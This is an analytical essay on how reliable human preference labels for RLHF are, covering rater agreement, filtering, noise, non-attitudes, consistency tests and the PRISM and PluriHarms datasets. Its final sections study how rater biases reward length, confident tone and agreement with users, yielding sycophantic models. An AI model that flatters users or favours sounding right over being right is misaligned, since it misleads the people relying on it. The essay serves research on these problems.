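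The last figure is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades put the documents in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It measures agreement between panels rather than individual raters, so it can't be compared with the kappas.

The two figures from 2022 are easier to convert to one scale. If the order of the responses is random and raters can't declare a tie, chance agreement is close to 50%, and kappa is roughly (2 × raw agreement) − 1. InstructGPT's 72.6% then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and Anthropic's 63% to about 0.26. However, InstructGPT's figure measures agreement among contractors, while Anthropic's measures agreement between crowdworkers and the people who designed the task.

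OpenAI and Anthropic also selected raters differently. OpenAI screened its contractors, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this partly selected people whose labels matched the researchers' own. The separate group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed with each other more often than the screened contractors did, although one would expect screening to raise agreement. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement. Bai, Jones and colleagues call their 63% agreement poor, but suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

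### How filtering raises agreement

HelpSteer3-Preference appears to have much higher rater agreement than the other preference data in the table. Much of the difference probably comes from filtering the labels before calculating kappa. For each pair, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most with one another, then dropped the pair if those three were still more than two points apart.

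The previous release, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), shows how much such steps can matter. The weighted kappa for its raw preferences was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero (22% of the samples) raised it further, to 0.878.

Keeping only the labels that agree most can produce high agreement even when raters choose at random. If five raters flip coins to choose between responses A and B, at least three must pick the same one, so the three most similar labels always agree perfectly. The effect in HelpSteer is weaker because the scale has six steps and many pairs had fewer than five raters, but it still raises the measured agreement. The 0.890 measures agreement among the labels that were kept, and a new rater given the same pairs would probably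 agree with them less often.

Some of the improvement in such datasets comes from clearer instructions rather than from removing raters and labels. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored responses on five qualities, and agreement on helpfulness started at 0.465. The researchers then clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Their vendor reviewed every label and removed raters who consistently disagreed with the rest. Agreement rose to 0.706, and a final filter raised it to 0.791. In total, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all the labels. The published figures don't separate the effect of clearer instructions from the effect of the deletions.

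Zhang and colleagues restored the pairs that the HelpSteer2 team had dropped for high disagreement, converted the helpfulness scores into preferences, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. This figure is a better guide to the agreement a developer can expect from ordinary raters than one calculated from the filtered data, though the filtered data may still be better for training.

### Why agreement cannot explain disagreement

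Suppose each rater independently has a 77% chance of picking response A over response B. Two raters agree if both pick A or both pick B, so they agree 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65% of the time.

When 77% of raters choose a short response over a long one, everyone may prefer the short one on a careful reading but misread the pair 23% of the time. Or everyone may read carefully, and 23% of people prefer the long one. If each person judges the pair once, the labels look the same in both cases. Hiring a thousand more raters would give a more precise estimate of the 77% but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

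Asking the same people again would distinguish the careless raters from those with settled tastes. The careless raters would repeat their earlier choice only 65% of the time, because they could misread each time, while the people with settled tastes would always repeat it. Real results would be less clear, because people may remember their first answer, and someone who misunderstands the instructions the same way each time will look settled.

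Checking whether raters give the same answer twice takes little extra work. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) included five repeated questions in its raters' work and reports each rater's self-consistency separately from the agreement between raters. Without a measure of self-consistency, a developer has to guess how much of the disagreement between raters is error.

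### What random answers do to a reward model

Careless answers weaken the measured preference even if they favour neither response. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer A to B, but 30% of all answers are coin flips. A then gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of the recorded choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting difference in reward between A and B is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. The coin flips reduce it from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90.

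A still wins, so the coin flips haven't taught the reward model to prefer the wrong response. They have made it treat a strong preference as a weaker one, and the loss is greatest where attentive raters agree most:

| Attentive raters who prefer A | Recorded choices for A | Log-odds without coin flips | Log-odds with 30% coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.5% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
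| 95% | 81.5% | 2.94 | 1.48 |
| 100% | 85% | No limit | 1.73 |

A response that every attentive rater rejects still gets 15% of the votes. Training balances reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a smaller difference in reward changes the assistant less. The developer could lower the penalty to compensate, but this won't restore the proportions between strong and weak preferences.

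If raters guess more on some topics than on others, that also distorts what the assistant learns. If 10% of answers about code and 50% of answers about moral dilemmas are coin flips, an 80% preference among attentive raters would produce a reward difference of 1.21 for code but only 0.62 for the dilemmas. The assistant would learn the moral preference about half as strongly, even though attentive raters held both equally.

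A common test of reward models would not detect this dilution. The test compares a model's predicted probabilities with how often crowdworkers actually chose each response. Bai, Jones and colleagues ran it and found a very good match for models trained only on helpfulness. A reward model trained on diluted labels would also pass, because the choices used to test it are diluted in the same way.

### Error or difference of opinion

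Developers who treat disagreement as error assume that each pair has a better response and that raters sometimes fail to identify it. They collect several labels, take the majority and discard pairs on which raters still disagree widely. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues say they discarded such pairs to avoid training on tasks where "the ground-truth preference cannot be confidently estimated". Developers can do this without believing that all disagreement is error. The HelpSteer2 team, for example, acknowledged that some of it comes from individual preference, and chose its cut-off as a compromise between noise and lost data.

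Researchers working on pluralistic alignment want models to represent differences in values. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) propose, among other things, an "Overton" response, which sets out several reasonable answers without picking one. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) describe the problem as hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is or what they want. An ordinary reward model reduces a stable 77 to 23 split among raters to a single reward difference of 1.21, which doesn't show that a minority disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training the reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, with a mean and a variance.

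Combining several raters' judgements seems to improve labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project on summarising text, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. Taking the most common choice of three raters raised this to 77%. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2022 study, the largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did, although the model was trained on crowdworkers' labels.

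These results fit the error reading and the other reading equally well. Stiennon and colleagues' raters also agreed with one another 72% of the time. If the same odds applied to every pair, each rater had about an 83% chance of picking the more popular response. The majority choice of three such raters would be the more popular response 92% of the time, and would match the choice of a researcher with the same 83% chance about 78% of the time, close to the 77% they observed. The calculation doesn't depend on why someone picks the less popular response. A majority of three is more likely than one rater to hold the majority opinion, and is therefore more likely to agree with a researcher drawn from the same population.

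Reward models trained on filtered data perform well, which is better evidence that disagreement between raters reflects error. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same base model on different datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one response is supposed to be better. The model scored 88.8% after training on the filtered HelpSteer2 dataset and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's much larger 2022 dataset. HelpSteer2 also had newer and stronger responses, so filtering may explain only part of the difference. And because RewardBench accepts only one answer per pair, it can't show whether filtering removed a minority's legitimate preference.

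Zhang and colleagues argue most directly against treating disagreement as noise. They collected pairs of responses where raters disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs where every label was a tie or a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these pairs from each dataset and recorded possible reasons for the disagreement, allowing several per pair.

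| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

They conclude that most of the disagreement comes from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". The examples make this plausible. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and sensible people could prefer either response.

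However, the researchers inferred these causes from the responses and did not ask the raters. When raters disagree about two responses of different lengths, the cause can also be one rater's carelessness. The table covers only pairs on which raters disagreed, so it doesn't show whether differences in length are less common among pairs on which they agreed. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

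Most of the causes of disagreement aren't differences in values, at least in the usual sense. A length setting might satisfy people who prefer shorter answers, without any need for a pluralistic theory of alignment. Disagreement over an unclear task calls for a clearer prompt or a clarifying question. Disagreements about safety and refusals are the closest to moral disagreement, and they were common in MultiPref but almost absent from HelpSteer2. The share of disagreement that reflects values therefore depends heavily on which prompts a developer includes.

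*Safe RLHF* (2023) suggests that agreement also depends on what raters are asked. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time about which response was more helpful and 66.5% about which was safer, but only 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference. Raters may differ in how much they value safety, or they may find it harder to judge both qualities at once. In either case, asking about each quality separately reduces disagreement, but the developer then has to decide how much weight to give safety.

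Zhang and colleagues' experiments with reward models provide stronger evidence that disagreement isn't simple noise. If it were, raters should split most often over responses of nearly equal quality, and a small difference in reward should be a good sign that a pair is divisive. The researchers tested this on pairs where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Ordinary reward models ranked a divisive pair as more divisive than one that wasn't 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

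Reward models that predicted a spread of opinion did better, and the versions that Zhang and colleagues designed scored 0.58 to 0.65. Something in the text must therefore make some pairs more divisive than others, which undermines the idea that raters err at random. But these scores are not far above chance, so a developer who used such a model to find contested pairs would miss many. Raters could also make more errors on confusing pairs than on clear ones, so predictable disagreement need not come from settled preferences.

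A developer who averages away real differences between raters trains a model that reflects only the majority's preferences, while one who treats rater errors as real differences may train a model to reflect a minority opinion that nobody holds. Both approaches assume that each rater had a preference to begin with, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute.

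## Whether a label reflects a preference at all

A rater who has to choose between two responses will usually pick one, whether or not they prefer it. Survey researchers noticed this problem in the 1960s, when people answered questions about policies on which they seemed to have no opinion.

### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If people were gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two, but this didn't happen on the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse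 concluded that some people held firm views on that question and the rest answered more or less at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes.

The clearest examples come from questions about things that don't exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which they had invented. About a third gave an opinion.

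Christopher Achen's *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) disputed Converse's conclusion. Achen reanalysed the same surveys and attributed most of the instability in people's answers to vague questions. Once he corrected for the error from vague questions, people's underlying opinions looked fairly stable. An unstable answer can therefore mean that someone has no opinion or that the question is poor, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

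Raters comparing two responses are better placed than Converse's respondents to form a real preference, because they can read what they are judging. Someone who has never thought about photosynthesis can still prefer one explanation of it to another. Non-attitudes are more likely when the responses hardly differ, or differ in something the rater can't judge, such as the accuracy of advice about a drug interaction. People who vote on abstract principles for a model are closer to Converse's respondents, since they have only a sentence to react to.

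### Preferences formed while answering

People can also form a preference while answering, and that preference then depends on how the researcher asks. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this with gambles in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). One bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average.

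Many people chose the safer bet in a pair but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. They seem to have focused more on the chance of winning when choosing, and on the size of the prize when pricing. Slovic later argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference from whatever the task draws attention to, because they have no existing one to report.

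Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding carries over well to preference labels, since developers also ask for both scores and choices. When Bansal and colleagues compared the two formats, scores and choices gave opposite winners in 14% of pairs. But Lichtenstein and Slovic picked pairs of bets that were nearly equal in value, where one bet had a better chance of winning and the other had a bigger prize. Two responses are in a similar position when one is briefer and the other is more detailed. The format has much less influence when one response is better in every respect.

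In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain one. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain programme, under which 400 people would die.

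A side-by-side comparison gives some protection against framing, because both responses appear under the same question. But the wording of the responses can also frame the same information differently. If one response gives an operation's survival rate as nine in ten and the other gives its death rate as one in ten, a rater may prefer the first.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people give unstable answers because they hold many considerations, some of which conflict, and answer from those that come to mind at that moment. Suppose a rater has seven considerations in favour of a neutral response to a political question and three against, and acts on whichever comes to mind first. The rater will favour the response 70% of the time but, if asked twice, will give the same answer only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A developer who saw only the 58% might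 think that the rater was guessing.

Zaller's account probably fits response comparisons better than Converse's, because the responses can bring considerations to the rater's mind. For example, a response that lists the risks of a tattoo will make the rater think about those risks.

### When a word means different things to different raters

Some raters have stable preferences but answer different questions. Psychometricians call a measure invariant if people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

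P(answer | trait, group) = P(answer | trait)

In *The Curious Case of Black "Conservatives"* (2024), Hakeem Jefferson tested a common survey question that asks Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. He argues that it works poorly for many Black Americans, who are less familiar with the terms as political scientists use them. Someone who chooses "conservative" may not hold the political views that a researcher would infer.

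Having raters compare two responses removes the effect of some raters tending to score higher than others. But it does almost nothing about raters interpreting "helpful" or "harmful" differently, because each rater applies their own interpretation to both responses.

### Four tests of consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues turn these findings into four tests that a developer can run on raters. The developer can ask the same question again later, reword it without changing its meaning, or swap the order of the responses. The developer can also check whether a rater's answers to related items, such as several questions about privacy, are consistent.

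For the first three tests, a rater's consistency is the share of items on which they gave the same answer both times. With two options, a rater who guesses will be consistent about 50% of the time. Raters can't be expected to repeat exact scores on a 100-point scale, so the researchers suggest counting two scores as the same if they are within 15 points. For related items, they use the correlation between the answers.

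They link each kind of failure to a cause. Different answers to a repeated question suggest a non-attitude, and sensitivity to rewording suggests a constructed preference. Sensitivity to order suggests the rater is taking shortcuts, while answers that don't fit together suggest a non-attitude or an unsettled view. These links are loose, since the rater in the example based on Zaller would often fail the repeat test despite a clear leaning, and so would a rater who was tired the second time.

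None of the four would reveal a difference in interpretation, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Ana and Ben compare two responses to a user whose dog has just died. One explains how to arrange a cremation and the other offers sympathy. Ana chooses the first because she takes "helpful" to mean informative, while Ben takes it to mean supportive and chooses the second. Each will repeat their choice next week and with the responses in the opposite order, and will choose similarly when the user has lost a job or failed an exam, so both will get perfect scores for consistency.

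Rewording the question to ask which response was "more informative" might expose the difference, because Ben would then switch. But that would be a different question, so the test would wrongly count his switch against him. The researchers recommend interviewing raters about how they reached their answers. They also recommend a statistical check called differential item functioning, which looks for items that people from different groups answer differently even though they are similar on the trait as a whole.

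### The inconsistent scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, the collection of scored conversations, they found pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same rater, using a program that compares the meanings of texts. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which was true of 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%).

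Not all of those pairs were true repeats. When the researchers required the prompt and the response to be identical, 65 of the 136 remained. Requiring the same model as well left 44. They sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | The rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
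| Measurement artefact, such as a misread response | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the cases in the table, but the researchers had already excluded every pair with scores less than 15 points apart, so 57% does not estimate the share of non-attitudes among PRISM scores or preference labels in general.

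To classify a case, the researchers considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the gap between the scores, whether reasonable criteria might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the exchange. They describe the final step as interpretive and give no figures for agreement between coders.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 exchanges with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual exchanges and none of the 18 with subjective, political or creative content. This pattern follows largely from their coding, because they had decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, although they take it as evidence that the categories capture real distinctions. All 44 cases had failed the same test, and the researchers separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences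 mainly by their own view of the content.

As with the "Hello" scores, the other responses on the screen could explain some of the cases. In one supposed non-attitude, the rater gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, in which the model answers a thank-you message by saying it is glad to have given useful tips on investing. The same reply to the same message is more likely to have come up twice in one conversation than in two separate ones. It may even have appeared twice on one screen, since PRISM showed two responses from the same model after the first turn. None of the researchers' listed filtering steps would have excluded such a pair. Giving identical texts different scores would still be odd, but it wouldn't show that the rater's opinion had changed between occasions.

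Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. That conclusion is hard to accept because the median is difficult to reconcile with the overall inconsistency rate of 19.9%. It fits much better with the 54.9% rate in a robustness check that uses the same similarity threshold but has 43,933 pairs.

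The larger pool may not contain repeats. The researchers say they matched pairs by their prompts. If they did not also match the responses, most pairs in the larger pool could be different responses to the same question, which raters are supposed to score differently. Four responses to one prompt make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply up to about 48,000 such pairs from opening responses alone.

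### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

The second dataset allows a cleaner test because everyone rated the same items, one at a time. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated 150 prompts by how harmful a helpful and accurate response would be. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 on the scale, and one about trafficking children across borders marked 100. The researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range.

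Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts among the 150, which gave them 673 pairs of ratings, each from a single rater. In 240 of these pairs (35.7%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

The headline rate again includes differences that raters were right to report. One researcher judged that only three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, the researcher thought one prompt should have seemed more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. Based on the appendix's figures for each pair, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt the researcher considered worse. Excluding these lowers the rate to 134 of 673, or about 20%.

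The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. In 47 of 281 ratings of these pairs (16.7%), the rater scored the two items more than 30 points apart.

| Equivalent pair | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5 of 100 |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 20 of 90 |
| How to manipulate boron levels in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 22 of 91 |

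The most extreme rater gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. The first was about "ignoring alarms" and the second about suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms. Ghafouri and colleagues regard these as the same dangerous request, and it's hard to disagree. But the raters as a group scored the prompts 15 points apart, so either many people responded to the wording or they saw a difference that the researchers didn't.

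Raters who scored two "equivalent" prompts differently may have had a reason. Li and colleagues allowed at most two versions of any original prompt into the final set, and the language model had written each version to a different level of harm. If the two prompts came from the same original, one was therefore meant to be more harmful. Even so, a small intended difference wouldn't justify a gap of 100 points.

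Of the 392 ratings of the four unequal pairs, 31 were more than 15 points in the wrong direction. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as probable non-attitudes, arguing that no coherent values could produce them. This is convincing for the rater who gave the milder cat prompt 100 and the more graphic one 6, but less so for two questions about household objects that people use to injure themselves. The supposedly safer version of these questions adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. A suspicious rater could read that as a cover story and score that version higher.

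With only seven pairs, the results depend heavily on which prompts happened to be similar. The researchers also ran their own survey of 15 people, in which two (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart to equivalent prompts.

PluriHarms also contains evidence that the ratings aren't mostly arbitrary. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it had only the average scores of all raters. Random answers to the first 100 prompts wouldn't have helped it predict the rest. Some of the improvement may come only from how high each person tends to score, but that tendency is still a stable feature of the rater.

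### Whether consistent raters are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters are more permissive, and that including them therefore makes content look less harmful than it is.

For this analysis they used a different measure. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, with at least five prompts, they calculated

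inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across prompts in general, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent scoring. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

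The ratio is a questionable measure of consistency in this dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately varied the harm of prompts on the same subject. One series begins with the legal steps for buying a firearm and ends with a request for a guide to smuggling guns. A careful rater would score these prompts across most of the scale and look inconsistent. A rater who gave every gun prompt the same score would have a ratio of 0 for that theme.

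The ends of the scale are another concern, because a strict rater whose scores are near 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the variance of the rater's own scores partly corrects for this, but may not fully do so. In an invented example of what can remain, two raters score three prompts about self-harm and three everyday questions that belong to no harm theme. They agree on the order of the self-harm prompts and make no errors, but one rater scores each of those prompts 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100.

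| Rater | Self-harm prompts | Everyday questions | Variance within theme | Variance overall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40, 60, 80 | 0, 0, 0 | 400 | 1,240 | 0.32 |
| Strict | 70, 90, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 233 | 2,347 | 0.10 |

The strict rater looks three times as consistent, though both hold equally settled views. Without the limit, the strict rater's last self-harm score would have been 110 and the ratio 0.15, so the limit accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the raters. The rest arises because the strict rater scores self-harm and everyday questions further apart, which raises the overall variance.

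Other invented scores can produce the opposite result, so the example doesn't show how much of the real correlation comes from arithmetic. It does show that stricter raters can appear more consistent even when nobody is answering at random. The evidence that unreliable raters are biased towards permissiveness is therefore weaker than a correlation of −0.65 suggests.

The same doubt affects the most striking result, that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority judgement, with 50 as the threshold for harm. They did this with all raters, then with only those below the median inconsistency ratio. A cut at the median removes half of all raters, although the paper's discussion describes the filter as removing only the most inconsistent ones.

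According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed the majority for 17 prompts (11.3% of 150), and using only the less consistent half reversed it for 11. The published figure may come from adding these to get 28 prompts, or 18.7%, unless the researchers used a smaller set of prompts. They don't compare the results with those from a randomly chosen half of the raters, which would also reverse some majorities. Li and colleagues had aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle three of the 11 harm levels, where changing a few raters can easily change the majority.

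### Carelessness, noise and averaging

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention, the simplest explanation for inconsistent ratings, doesn't fully account for them, because the inconsistency persists among raters who passed attention checks. The checks in PluriHarms were three items that told people to give a score within a certain range, and Li and colleagues excluded the eight of 108 participants who failed any of them. The remaining raters also scored plainly harmful prompts far higher than plainly harmless ones, with averages of 92 and 7.

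The three attention checks rule out people who clicked at random throughout, but they often miss occasional lapses. Someone who stops reading on one item in ten has a 73% chance of reading all three checks.

The Goldman Sachs pair supports the researchers' reply better than the attention checks do. A random click lands more than 30 points from a true score of 6 about 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a true score of 50. If carelessness caused most of the large gaps, they should have been most common on the Goldman Sachs questions, but they were four to five times as common on the two technical pairs. Raters may have skimmed the technical prompts more, but it seems more likely that many didn't know how dangerous the requests were and judged them by their wording.

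Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer noise models exist, but a developer who used one would still need their categories to discard empty answers and to repeat questions more carefully where the answers depend on wording. They add that standard noise models are least suited to errors that lean towards permissiveness, but that point depends on the inconsistency ratio.

They similarly argue that adding raters does not average out an error the raters share. If everyone sees the reactor prompt in its less alarming wording, many will score it too low for the same reason, and more raters will only make the developer more confident in the low score.

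Screening raters by background wouldn't help much either, because age, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio.

Ghafouri and colleagues admit that they haven't tested whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers produces a better reward model, and they call the wider prevalence of the problem an open question. They were more cautious in an earlier abstract, where they wrote that their framework "raises the question of whether" RLHF treats noise as signal. In the final abstract, they assert that much of current practice does so.

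### Choices that raters fail to recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters know what they chose. In the experiment, 50 crowdworkers chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. The crowdworkers objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

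One participant had chosen a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised the swapped-in response as specific and accurate.

The results fit Wu's reading that the task constructs preferences, but they don't establish it. The page showed only one response, so participants had to rely on memory, and people often forget the details of a text that they had good reasons to prefer. Some may have noticed and said nothing. Some explanations fitted the original choice, which suggests that part of the preference had survived. Real labelling systems record the original choice, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The result casts more doubt on written reasons than on labels, because people can confidently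 explain a choice they never made.

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect reward models by reversing a random share of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 data before training. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average difference in reward between chosen and rejected responses in a small model, while the same drop in a larger model took 32.6%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed.

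A reward model can tolerate more labels that reflect no preference than those percentages suggest. A rater with no preference picks each response half the time, so replacing 20% of labels with random choices reverses only 10% of all labels. To halve the reward difference, about a third of the labels would have to be replaced with random choices for the small model and about two-thirds for the larger one, in addition to any labels in Anthropic's data that already reflect no preference.

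Non-attitudes are probably more common when two responses are close, since raters are more likely to guess on those pairs. Wu reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs to test the effect of errors there. This changed which response the small model preferred in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels came from the clearest 30%. Raters who guessed on all the close pairs would have a smaller effect, because about half of their labels would still match the originals.

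## When raters agree on the wrong thing

A habit that most raters share can reverse a measured preference, while guessing makes the preference look weaker than it is but rarely reverses it. Raters may reward something they can easily see, such as length or a confident tone, instead of the quality the developer asked about. If they can't check whether a response is right, they may judge it by how right it sounds.

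Suppose response A is worse than response B by 0.5 in reward when judged on accuracy and usefulness alone. A is also longer, and the raters' preference for length adds 0.8 to its reward. A then leads by 0.3, so under the Bradley–Terry formula it wins 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57% of comparisons. The majority of 11 raters would pick A 69% of the time, the majority of 101 raters 93% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost always. As the developer collects more labels, the estimate of A's lead gets closer to 0.3 and not to the −0.5 that accuracy and usefulness alone would give.

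Agreement between raters gives no warning of this:

| Reward advantage from length | Raters who choose the worse response | How often two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 51% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 79% |

Raters who strongly prefer longer responses agree with each other far more often than raters with no length preference, but they almost always agree on the worse response. A developer who chose the group with higher agreement would choose the wrong one. Yang and colleagues warn that with both rubrics and comparisons, raters can converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality. Asking each rater twice wouldn't help either, because the same preference for length would lead them to the same choice.

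### Confidence and factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language. The models produced 1,500 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

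The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without any special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers suspect that cautious responses contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Carelessness doesn't explain this well. In an earlier part of the study, which covered 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers scored it below the competing response more than 97% of the time. Their agreement on factual errors was a respectable 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. But they also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although a true statement remains true when it doesn't answer the question, and the instructions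 had told them to judge facts in absolute terms. They seem to have formed an overall impression that influenced their specific judgements.

In the same part of the study, overall scores fell sharply when a response refused a reasonable request but only slightly when it contained a factual error. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize these refusals more than factual errors.

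Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but that may be because good responses sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, though one model is weak evidence that RLHF caused this. The researchers concede that their own error counts aren't neutral either.

The models in this study are long obsolete, but the wider problem persists with better models and better-qualified raters. In 2026, Yang and colleagues gave lawyers documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. The lawyers stopped favouring the excellent document when the weaker one was longer.

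### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, then used a regression to see which features predicted the raters' choices.

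Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters chose. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Starting from even odds, that is a reward advantage of about 0.24, far less than the 0.8 for length in the example above. On these figures, raters mildly prefer agreement but would still choose a correction that was clearly better.

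Raters might choose an agreeable response because agreement is pleasant, or because they don't know the user is wrong. In a second experiment, relevant to the latter explanation, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to a user who believed one of them. One response corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. These raters had not written the prompts, so flattery can't explain their errors, though some may have held the same misconception.

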